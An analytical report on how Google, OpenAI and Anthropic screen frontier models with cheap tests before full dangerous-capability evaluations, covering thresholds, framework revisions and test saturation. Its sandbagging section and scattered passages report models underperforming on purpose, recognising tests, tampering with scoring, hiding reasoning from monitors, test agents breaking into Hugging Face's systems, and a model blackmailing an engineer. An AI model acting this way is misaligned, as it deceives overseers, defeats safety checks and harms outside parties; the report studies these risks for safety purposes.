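The more expensive tests gave less alarming results. Gemini 3 Pro's written answers to open-ended questions were generally accurate but offered little that was new, and they left out details that a poorly resourced attacker would need. Experts also acted out attack scenarios, compared the model's help with what they could find on the web, and found that the model mostly saved time. Outside testers in biology and chemistry reported that it could save trained users time but was of minimal and sometimes negative use to people with less training. Google also considered early results from a laboratory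 trial that included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google lists these sources as evidence for its conclusion but does not list the multiple-choice scores.

Google ran the full set of these tests on "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro, not on the version it released. It carried the results over because its general capability tests showed no material change between the two. As a precaution, staff ran limited extra tests on the final version, which did not give enough evidence that a full re-evaluation was needed. Google also reused results from an earlier version for stealth, situational awareness and the outside testing, but it reported cyber results for the final model.

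Some reuse of this kind is unavoidable, because engineers may still be adjusting a model shortly before release. But Google looked for evidence that a re-evaluation was necessary, whereas a more cautious developer would look for evidence that it was unnecessary. The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions when the extra tests are small.

Suppose the extra test has 100 questions and the earlier version gets half of them right. If the final version is truly 10 points better, the measured difference will have a standard error of about 7 points, so the test won't show a statistically significant gain about 70% of the time. Comparing the two versions question by question and repeating each question would both help, but a short test can easily miss a change of that size. For the same reason, the flat virology score doesn't prove that Gemini 3 Pro was no better at virology.

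Google may be able to test how well its general benchmarks detect changes in dangerous capabilities. During development, it ran the cyber, manipulation and AI research evaluations on several versions of Gemini 3 Pro. For each pair of versions, it could compare whether the general benchmarks flag a change with how much the dangerous-capability results differ. This would show how often the benchmarks miss a change in dangerous capabilities, which outsiders cannot currently find out. It would not show how often the screen catches a dangerous model (its sensitivity), because Google judged that no version of Gemini 3 Pro had reached a critical level.

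### Manipulation: a cheap test beside a study of people

The same report contains a small direct comparison between a cheap test and an expensive one. Google wanted to know whether Gemini 3 Pro was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at manipulating people. The cheap test was automated. One chatbot played a user who had to make a decision, the model talked to it, and a program measured how often the model used manipulative techniques. (Google also applied this measure to conversations from its study of people.)

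For the expensive test, Google recruited 610 people online. Some talked to a model instructed to change their minds, and others read flashcards with common arguments. Researchers measured how much people's opinions changed and whether they were willing to donate to a cause or sign a petition.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the automated test. In the human study, both models changed minds more than the flashcards did on most measures, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. The results were not near the alert threshold. If Google had used the automated test as a screen, Gemini 3 Pro's result would have triggered the human study, which found no clear increase in danger.

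This is only one comparison, and a study of that size could miss a small improvement, but it suggests that attempts at manipulation predict success poorly. Google relies mainly on the human study to judge the critical level. That seems the right choice, though it makes each check on a new version slower and more expensive.

### The biology alert that disappeared

A developer that sets its own thresholds can also change them, and Google's biology results are a good test of whether that matters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, reports that the model reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. On 22 September Google published version 3 of its framework.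 In November it reported that Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and generally stronger model, did not reach the alert threshold.

The definition of the critical level had changed in between. The definition Google applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro required a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event", as quoted in the AI Agent Index, a survey of AI agents hosted by MIT. Under the new definition, a model reaches the critical level if it would help people with low to medium resources, in specific scenarios, enough to add expected harm at severe scale. Google DeepMind (2025) said version 3 drew on lessons from using the earlier versions.

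Google says the result differs because the revised framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The earlier method focused on what a model could do in isolation, while the new one is meant to estimate how much additional harm would result from people using the model. This is a reasonable aim, and Google kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro despite the change.

But Gemini 3 Pro does not look weaker than Deep Think in the published scores. It did better on LAB-Bench and about the same on the virology test. The alert most likely went away because the rule changed. Google could settle the matter by applying both versions of the framework to both models. If Deep Think would also have stayed below the new alert threshold, its alert was a false alarm by the new standard. And if Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed the old threshold, the revision removed a warning about a model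 that was about to go on sale. Google's report includes neither result, so readers cannot check whether the recalibration was justified.

Version 3.1 restored a lower level of concern, called a tracked level. For CBRN, this level covers help that creates a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. Google's first misalignment level, for a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine human control, was a critical level in the Gemini 3 Pro report. Version 3.1 uses almost the same words for a tracked level. This change removes the need for a safety case, a structured written argument that the risk is acceptable. However, the tracked level has explicit rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, which the old, exploratory level lacked.

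### Where the alerts stand

Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro and gave it a full evaluation in February 2026. It had stronger cyber skills than Gemini 3 Pro, but was still above the cyber alert threshold and below the critical level. Its Deep Think mode did considerably worse in cyber once Google DeepMind accounted for the cost of the extra computing. That cost matters because Google is trying to measure the danger of a model making attacks cheaper.

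The model stayed below every other alert threshold, including the one for AI research. Google measures AI research ability with tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches a human-written solution. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, so the alert threshold must be above 1.27, well past the human reference. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training program from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google defends using RE-Bench by arguing that it covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model with a low score is unlikely to speed up AI progress much, but this argument gets weaker as scores rise.

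The February model card gives few further details. *Gemini 3.1 Pro aces benchmarks, I suppose*, a commentary on the release, criticizes Google for publishing only a quick summary of its safety tests.

The position changed with Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far more detailed, at 217 pages. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three levels: the critical level for cyber, the critical level for CBRN with respect to biological information, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. "Unmitigated" means without Google's safeguards. Google also found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated, but that there was no significant acceleration of the whole process.

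| Model | Framework | Cyber | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Version 2 | Alert reached | Alert reached; critical level later ruled out |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Version 3 | Alert reached | Below alert |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Version 3 | Alert reached | Below alert |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Version 3.1 | Cannot rule out approaching the critical level | Cannot rule out approaching the critical level (biology) |

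"Approaching" is ambiguous here. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google said that if it could not rule out that a model had reached a critical level, it would add safeguards as if the model had. A model that is only approaching the level might just have crossed the alert threshold. Either way, Google decided that Argon needed new safeguards.

In CBRN, Google's models went from below the alert threshold to this position in eight months. If the safety buffer worked as Google described, some model tested in between should have set off the alert first. Google released other models in that period, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, and one of them may have done so. If none did, capabilities grew faster than the buffer allowed for. Deep Think had set off the old alert 14 months before Argon. Google judged then that Deep Think was below the critical level, but an alert is supposed to come before a model reaches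 that level. In hindsight, that alert looks more useful than the two clean results that followed.

A full evaluation can also miss a danger if the model recognises that it is being tested. Google found records in which Gemini 3 Pro showed it knew it was in an artificial environment. In one case it considered underperforming on purpose but rejected the idea, and Google's checks found no example of it doing so. According to thezvi, Argon recognises tests much more often, but evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed. A model that held back on both the screen and the full evaluation would pass both, and even a random audit would record the screen as correct.

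Google has since released two more Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Neon. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Carbon, announced in late October, scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can tell if software flaws are exploitable. Google first gave Carbon to a limited group of cyber defenders, with safeguards built on Argon's. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* describes the wider release that followed. Neon, which is faster than Carbon and costs less than Carbon's standard price, came out in November.

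Whether Carbon or Neon needed a full assessment depends on how Google classifies it. Under the framework, versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. If Carbon and Neon share Argon's original training run, a change check could have been enough. Otherwise, each needed a full assessment before general release.

The launch coverage of both models focuses on benchmark scores and prices, so Argon's results are the best available guide to the status of the alerts in December 2026. Screening for cyber risk now adds little, because version 3.1 has only one critical level for cyberattacks and Google already treats Argon as a model that may be close to it. Unless Google adds a higher level, the more pressing question for a stronger model like Carbon is whether its safeguards work.

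## OpenAI: scalable evaluations and expert deep dives

Google fully tests every new frontier model and uses screening tests only to decide whether later versions need full testing. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which took effect in April 2025, allows even a new flagship model to be released based on automated tests and a committee's review, provided its scores are low enough.

The framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning the automation of AI research. Each has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process on its own. High models need strong safeguards before release,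 and Critical models also need them during development.

OpenAI calls its screens "scalable evaluations". They are automated tests of skills that stand in for the dangerous capability, and each has an "indicative threshold", a trigger score that OpenAI sets in advance. Its full evaluations, called "deep dives", can include expert red-teaming, outside testing and laboratory studies. OpenAI explains in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it can now improve models without a major new training run, so it needs tests that keep up. Deep dives are meant to check that the automated tests are "measuring the right things".

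### An optional deep dive

OpenAI runs the automated tests on every model within the framework's scope before release. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee appointed by OpenAI's leadership. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores are below their triggers, it can conclude that the model has not crossed one and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a deep dive if it needs more evidence. Leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group.

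A score above the trigger therefore doesn't automatically lead to a deep dive. The group can go straight to safeguards, which is cautious and saves time. But OpenAI also calls the decision a "holistic judgment", and the text doesn't explicitly prohibit the group from clearing a flagged model without further tests.

The group can also order a deep dive on a model with low scores, which is the only way to discover a dangerous capability that the automated tests missed. The framework mentions "periodic deeper dives" to validate the automated tests, but sets no interval or minimum number.

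OpenAI's earlier rule was a little firmer. According to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety report on a web-research tool, the group analysed the data further whenever a score reached its trigger or seemed to be approaching it. That analysis didn't have to include new tests, but including scores close to the trigger gave OpenAI a small safety buffer. Version 2 mentions models "nearing" a threshold only at the Critical level, and even at that level it leaves the deep dive to the group's discretion.

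### High precision and high recall

OpenAI says it wants tests that give "high precision and high recall indications" of whether a model has reached a threshold. Recall is another name for sensitivity. Precision is the share of flagged models that have reached the threshold, so when a screen has low precision, many of its flags are false alarms.

It is hard for one screening test to have both high recall and high precision. In a hypothetical case with 40 checkpoints and a correlation of 0.7, flagging 8 checkpoints gives a recall of 69% and a precision of 35%. Flagging 24 raises recall to 97% but cuts precision to 16%. Since a deep dive can remove the false alarms, the screen mainly needs high recall.

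OpenAI sets no target for precision or recall in the framework and gives no method for calculating them. It has published trigger scores for its biology tests, but apparently no figures for either measure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, criticizes the document for containing little about the tests, so readers have to look for them in system cards, the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models.

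To estimate precision, OpenAI would need to report how often deep dives on flagged models confirmed the screen's result. To estimate recall, it would also need deep dives on models that passed, ideally chosen at random, as the worked example explained. In both cases, it would need to explain why it picked each model. The experts should also reach their verdict before seeing the automated scores. Otherwise, the two results may agree partly because the scores influenced the experts. OpenAI's description of deep dives as "validating the scalable evaluations' findings" suggests that the experts would often know what the screen had found.

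### o3: below High on mixed scores

OpenAI first used the new framework in April 2025, for o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes automated tests throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, followed by a final round on the versions OpenAI planned to release. The Safety Advisory Group placed both models below High in all three areas.

The biology scores were less clear than that verdict. On a set of virology questions, both models beat the human average of 40%, but so did the much older GPT-4o. On questions about tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working in a laboratory, both beat the 80th percentile of PhD experts (63%) but not the experts' consensus answers (80%). On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, no version reached the expert consensus of 54%. Only a version of o3 that could browse the web and had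 not been trained to refuse beat the median expert's 42%.

OpenAI doesn't say which of these human scores was the trigger, so it is unclear whether o3 set off the screen. On the tacit knowledge test, o3 would have crossed a trigger of 63% but not one of 80%. OpenAI did warn that its models were "on the cusp" of High in biology. The American and British government institutes also tested o3's biological abilities, but OpenAI's summary of outside testing gives none of their results. Judging by the published evidence, OpenAI based its decision on automated tests.

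In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, o3 solved 59% of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges when given 12 attempts at each. OpenAI judged this insufficient for a High capability rating. OpenAI also built a simulated network for a small online shop. In 30 trials, o3 never completed the attack on this network unaided, and it also failed when given a rough plan. It succeeded fairly often only when it was given part of the solution code.

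Pattern Labs, an outside security company, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It concluded that o3 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. This was in effect an audit of a model that had passed the screen, and it agreed with the screen's result. But one flagship model is a very small sample, and Pattern Labs' challenges were fairly short tasks, so they may miss some of the same capabilities that the screen misses.

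### Biology: High as a precaution

OpenAI soon stopped rating its strongest models below High for biological risk. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, a High rating for biological risk. OpenAI then treated gpt-5-thinking, its main reasoning model, the same way. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied the High rating to all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including the two cheaper ones.

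OpenAI can rate a model High without having proved that the model can help a novice. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that ability, even without direct evidence.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, gives the trigger scores for the four biology tests at the High level alongside the results.

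| Test | Questions | Trigger score | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Open-ended protocol questions | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts refusals as correct because OpenAI trains Astra to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal would otherwise look like ignorance. This adjustment raises the number of triggers Astra crosses from two to three out of four. OpenAI doesn't say how many a model must cross to be rated High. If one is enough, the set of tests has high recall and low precision. If all four were required, the screen would not have flagged Astra.

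The open-ended protocol test looks especially weak as a screen. Its benchmark is still 54%, as in the o3 card, but OpenAI now describes that figure as the 80th percentile of experts instead of their consensus. Seventeen months after o3, Astra still scores about 9 points below it, even with refusals counted as correct. Astra's raw virology score, by contrast, is 25 points above that test's trigger. Two of the three tests that Astra did trigger, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated, and OpenAI is considering retiring them, which would leave one test that Astra triggered and one that it didn't.

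OpenAI also drew on red-teaming, outside testing and earlier uplift studies, but its stated reason for the High rating is the three automated results. It adds that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". OpenAI therefore applies safeguards before it has results from those studies, if it runs them at all. This is sensible because a laboratory trial takes longer than a release cycle. If the High rating turns out to be wrong, biologists will have faced unnecessary restrictions, which is much better than releasing a dangerous model without safeguards.

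The drawback is that OpenAI learns little about its screen. It won't know the screen's precision until it has trial results for the flagged models. The screen also now flags OpenAI's strongest models at the High level, so they can't show whether it misses dangerous models. A laboratory trial with an older model such as o3 could still help show whether the 2025 screen missed a model that was already over the threshold.

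#### Ruling out Critical

At the Critical level, OpenAI relied on automated tests to clear Astra, so a mistake would be a miss. The four tests ask a model to predict the results of laboratory experiments, such as how a mutation changes a protein's function. No version of Astra crossed a trigger:

- It scored 0.528 against a trigger of 0.600 on predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble properly.
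- On the protein function test its best score was 0.40, and the trigger was 0.60.
- On a test of which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, it reached 0.45 against 0.75.
- The last test, on how a virus and its bacterial host evolve together, uses a measure like training loss, so lower is better. Astra's best result was 12.58, and the trigger was 9.40.

OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra did not need Critical safeguards in biology. It acknowledges that the triggers for the last three tests were difficult to set, and calls them preliminary. It chose them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests also cover only part of the threshold, because none of the four directly measures creative thinking, which OpenAI lists as another obstacle to making a new biological threat. A deep dive on a model that passed the tests would be most useful for examining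 this ability.

### Astra in cybersecurity: experts after a perfect score

In cybersecurity, fast progress made trigger scores hard to use. Axios reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A safety buffer would have had to cover 49 points of growth in three months. OpenAI said it would instead plan as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

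Six months later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said that early test results and expert assessments meant it could not rule out that Astra had reached the next threshold, Critical. A model is Critical in cyber if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI tightened security and paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, then continued testing.

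OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and described the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of writing attacks for known software flaws. The test could no longer measure improvement, and OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen some of the material in training, so the company built a newer version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On the new version, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

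Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, including one that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. The Critical definition concerns unknown flaws in real systems, so these tests are much closer to it than ExploitBench is. The tests seem to have counted most in the final decision, and expert assessments had already contributed to the August warning.

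By then, OpenAI had also learned that running a cheap automated test can be dangerous. In July 2026, agents running a cyber test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the model responsible was another unreleased OpenAI model. A developer that screens many checkpoints for hacking ability has to contain every one of them, including those it doesn't plan to release.

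OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now monitors all tests with tools on models at least as capable as Sol. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the model. This increase is modest for a screen, but it applies to every checkpoint.

### Which versions OpenAI has to test

The framework applies to any release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release to the public, and any agent that is a big step forward, even if it is used only inside the company.

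The framework covers small updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) only if their capabilities increase by an "unexpectedly significant" amount. OpenAI says that a model it distils or fine-tunes from one below the High capability threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. This is reasonable for distillation, because the smaller model is usually weaker than the original. Fine-tuning is riskier, since extra training on biology or hacking could add dangerous skills that the original lacked. OpenAI also has to run some test to notice an unexpected increase, but it doesn't specify which one in the framework.

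OpenAI seems to test more than this rule requires. When it updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August 2026, it made a new decision on each model in all three areas and kept the same safeguards. Its *Deployment safety* page also lists separate reports for later updates, including GPT-6.1 Terra and two October updates to GPT-6 Luna.

For checkpoints still in development, the framework calls for a test only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The forecast therefore acts as an earlier screen, but OpenAI hasn't published what forecast would trigger a test. OpenAI tested o3's intermediate checkpoints anyway, and it tested Astra nearly a month before release. Without the early Astra test, OpenAI would have had much less time to add the protections that a Critical model needs during development.

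### The 2026 revisions

OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The newer document keeps the automated tests and their preset levels, but clarifies that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, while a high score on them doesn't show that it has. Such a test needs high recall but can have low precision. This standard is more realistic than the 2025 aim of having both, though OpenAI gives no figures for either.

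In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first warning about Astra, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI now writes safety cases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. Reviews at fixed stages make OpenAI less likely to release a model based on one low score. However, OpenAI says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

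### Models that underperform on purpose

All these procedures assume a model is trying to do well on the tests. OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for a model performing differently in a safety test than in real use. Deliberate underperformance is a particular problem for a screening test, because a model that scores below the trigger may get no further testing. The questions also look like exam questions, which makes them easy to recognise as a test.

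On TroubleshootingBench, Astra's raw score was equivalent to about 76 correct answers out of 156, and the trigger was about 57. A model with the same ability could get under the trigger by giving only about 19 more wrong answers than Astra.

Under the framework, testers can either find a way to draw out the model's real ability or use a "conservative upper bound" on what it would have scored if it had tried. OpenAI's adjustment for refusals is such a bound, and on the tacit knowledge test it adds the equivalent of 16 correct answers out of 60. The adjustment works because testers can see refusals, but a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. If testers assumed that every wrong answer might be deliberate, the upper bound would always be 100% and the screen would flag every model.

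A more useful bound needs other evidence. Testers could fine-tune the model on similar questions and see whether its score jumps, or compare several versions of it. On some Critical biology tests, OpenAI ran both Astra and a version without refusal training, and on the protein function test it reported the higher score. This comparison would show if one version scored below its ability, but not if both did.

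The evidence that models can sandbag has become stronger. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o3 and o4-mini sometimes underperformed on tests when this served a goal that the testers had strongly pushed them to follow. METR saw no sandbagging by o3, but according to OpenAI's summary, sandbagging might not have been visible in the model's outputs. METR did find that o3 cheated to raise its score. In 5 of 24 runs of one programming task, the model tampered with the scoring, in some cases making its program appear to run implausibly fast.

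OpenAI reports that Astra could underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. It is also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which many monitors read. These tests show what Astra can do under instruction, but not that it holds back by choice. OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall, but says that models' awareness of being tested limits what it can conclude from its alignment results.

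A model can sometimes work out details of a test that it wasn't told. One biology test, since retired, gave a model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target, without saying that only one would. Some intermediate checkpoints of the model inferred from a setting whose name included "single_true" that only one protein would bind. They could use that information to score higher, but a model that understands how a test works could also deliberately score lower.

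The final version of Astra scored 0.0% on the same test, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Picking one protein at random would be right a fifth of the time, so the zero probably reflects a problem with the test or with the model's approach to it. Still, an unexplained drop in a stronger model is one of the few signs of sandbagging that a screening test can produce.

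## Anthropic: a numerical trigger adopted and then dropped

OpenAI's triggers are scores on particular tests, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried a more general trigger. From October 2024 to February 2026, its policy called for a full evaluation once a model had improved by a set amount since the last one, or once six months of smaller improvements had built up. Anthropic then replaced that rule with regular reports and its own judgement of whether a new model is much more capable.

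### The two-step assessment

The last version of the rule is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The policy (RSP) matches capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the default. A model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a biological or similar weapon needed ASL-3, with stronger protection against misuse and theft.

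Staff began with a "preliminary assessment", a screen that compared a model with the last one to have had a full evaluation. (Anthropic called the full evaluation a "comprehensive assessment".) The model counted as "notably more capable" in either of two cases:

- It did better on automated tests in risk-relevant areas, by an amount worth at least a fourfold increase in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated.

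The executive in charge of the policy could also order a full evaluation at any time. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

Effective compute expresses a test result as an equivalent amount of training compute. Suppose, as an invented example, that with older methods each fourfold increase in training compute lowers a model's loss on code and scientific text by 7%. If a new model uses only twice the compute of the old one, but better data and algorithms also bring its loss down by 7%, its effective compute has risen fourfold and it needs a full evaluation.

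This trigger is attractive because nobody has to know which score is dangerous. But Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets, and an average can hide a jump in one skill, as Google's general benchmarks can. Anthropic called measuring effective compute "an open research question".

The calendar rule covered gains that effective compute leaves out. Effective compute describes the model after its first phase of training, in which it learns to predict text. Engineers can then make the same model far more useful by fine-tuning it, writing better prompts or giving it better tools. Anthropic had no way to measure those gains, so it used elapsed time instead. Six months therefore counted the same regardless of how much work had gone into agents.

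Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much could change in six months. For a different part of the policy, it estimated that from 2018 to 2024 training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and fine-tuning and similar work added a factor of 3, for a total of about 35-fold a year. At that rate, the gain over six months would be about sixfold (√35). Compute and algorithms alone would take nearly seven months to reach fourfold, so the six-month limit would usually have triggered the evaluation first.

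Anthropic hoped to finish each full evaluation within about a month, by which time the gain would be about eightfold. Version 1 of the policy, from 2023, had called for a sixfold safety buffer and tests every three months, which is about a 2.4-fold gain at the same rate. Anthropic lengthened the interval because frequent testing left teams too little time to improve their methods, and it dropped the sixfold figure because evaluation science could not support a precise one. Both reasons are fair, but the slower schedule needed a larger buffer, and version 2 replaced the buffer with only informal forecasts.

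### What counted as ruling a danger out

In a full evaluation, Anthropic had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even with improvements outsiders might make in the following months. Staff had to map the most likely routes to harm, test for the skills those routes required and show that a realistic attacker could not get much more out of the model. They tested versions without safety training and forecast how far scores would rise before the next full evaluation.

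If Anthropic couldn't make that case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It would apply ASL-3 safeguards and then check that the model didn't need ASL-4.

This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the developer. Evidence about a model near a threshold is often inconclusive, because weak elicitation can lower scores. If inconclusive results counted as safe, a developer would benefit from having weak tests. Counting them as dangerous makes weak tests cost the developer money, which gives it a reason to build better ones, but it also causes more false alarms.

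Anthropic applied the rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *System card*, a summary of the biology chapter of Anthropic's safety report, lists tests ranging from knowledge questions to expert red-teaming and an uplift trial. In the trial, the model's help made participants about 2.5 times as successful, a result that The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* describes as just below the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. If the policy had required proof of danger, Anthropic would probably have released Opus 4 at ASL-2 on the same results, as it did the smaller Sonnet 4.

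The stakes also gave Anthropic a bad incentive to avoid concluding that a model had crossed a higher threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that crossing one would have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause in development.

### An easier stand-in for automated AI research

A model would reach one of those higher thresholds, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. That is hard to test, because a researcher's job is long and varied. Anthropic therefore allowed itself to rule the threshold out with something easier, a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. (It called this ability a "checkpoint", though it has nothing to do with saved versions of a model.)

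The reasoning is that if a model can't do an afternoon of programming, it can't do a researcher's whole job. Success on the tasks is much weaker evidence that it can, since research also involves choosing problems and noticing when results are wrong. Once a model could do the tasks, Anthropic was to start testing for the full threshold. Anthropic also aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by then, and would publish an update on its progress.

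In version 1, success on similar tasks would have automatically triggered the requirement for ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic later decided that the ability wasn't dangerous enough to trigger that requirement, and used the threshold to screen for a higher one instead.

A stand-in like this works only until models pass it. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that confidently ruling it out was getting harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". On one measure, Opus 4.6 could already manage software tasks of about 12 hours. Anthropic responded by publishing a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, which was a reasonable precaution but did not establish whether the model could do a researcher's job.

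### The argument on LessWrong

Outsiders had found weak points in the two-step assessment as soon as version 2 appeared in October 2024. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that Anthropic had promised to run the preliminary assessment "routinely" without setting an interval. If staff ran it every two months, they might check after five and a half months, find that six had not yet passed, and not check again until seven and a half. At the growth rate above, the gain since the last full evaluation would be about sixfold at six months and about ninefold by that later check.

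The critic wanted a clear promise of a full evaluation at least every six months. An employee on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that the policy already contained one. Another commenter thought the six-month limit applied to when an evaluation started, since staff can't know in advance how long it will take. The critic agreed that Anthropic surely intended to wait no longer than six months, but mainly wanted a commitment that outsiders could use to compare companies. That request seems fair, since one more sentence in the policy would have met it.

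The more important disagreement was about elicitation. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It also hadn't designed the tests in one risk area to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic still called the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" low.

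The critic didn't believe this, and quoted Anthropic's report on Claude 3, in which staff expected that they had substantially under-elicited the model. The employee then made a more precise claim, which the critic had already accepted: there had been significant under-elicitation, but the model was so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it over them.

Anthropic was probably right about Claude 3, but the employee's argument gets weaker as models approach the thresholds.

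Anthropic's "yellow line" was the score above which it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the real threshold, the "red line". For autonomy, the yellow line was success on at least half of five tasks. A commenter in the thread also noted that these tasks seemed about as hard as those that defined the red line, which would leave almost no buffer between the two.

With only five tasks, the result also depends heavily on chance. A model that can do 60% of all such tasks would have about a 32% chance of passing two or fewer of the five, in which case the screen would miss it. Anthropic reduced this risk by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how reliable the model was on each task.

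### Models outgrow the quick tests

By early 2026, saturation had undermined the biology screen. In the announcement of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic said its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that their risks were low. It said high scores weren't a strong argument that risks were high either, and called this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

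Saturation makes a rule-out test useless. The test can clear a model only if the model scores low, and new models no longer do. It sends every model on to the full evaluation, so it misses no dangerous models but saves no money.

The full evaluations were also inconclusive. Anthropic had supported the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran with novices, but it found the results ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial's results came in. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported seven sets of biology tasks, including long virology problems and part of LAB-Bench. It also ran a virology uplift trial and expert red-teaming, some of it with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

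Saturation has also affected tests of autonomy. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi discussed the July 2026 safety report on Opus 5 and complained that these tests were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was deciding on "vibes". That is a little harsh, because Anthropic had other evidence, including an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the index, while Claude Fable 5, a model from June, scored 161.

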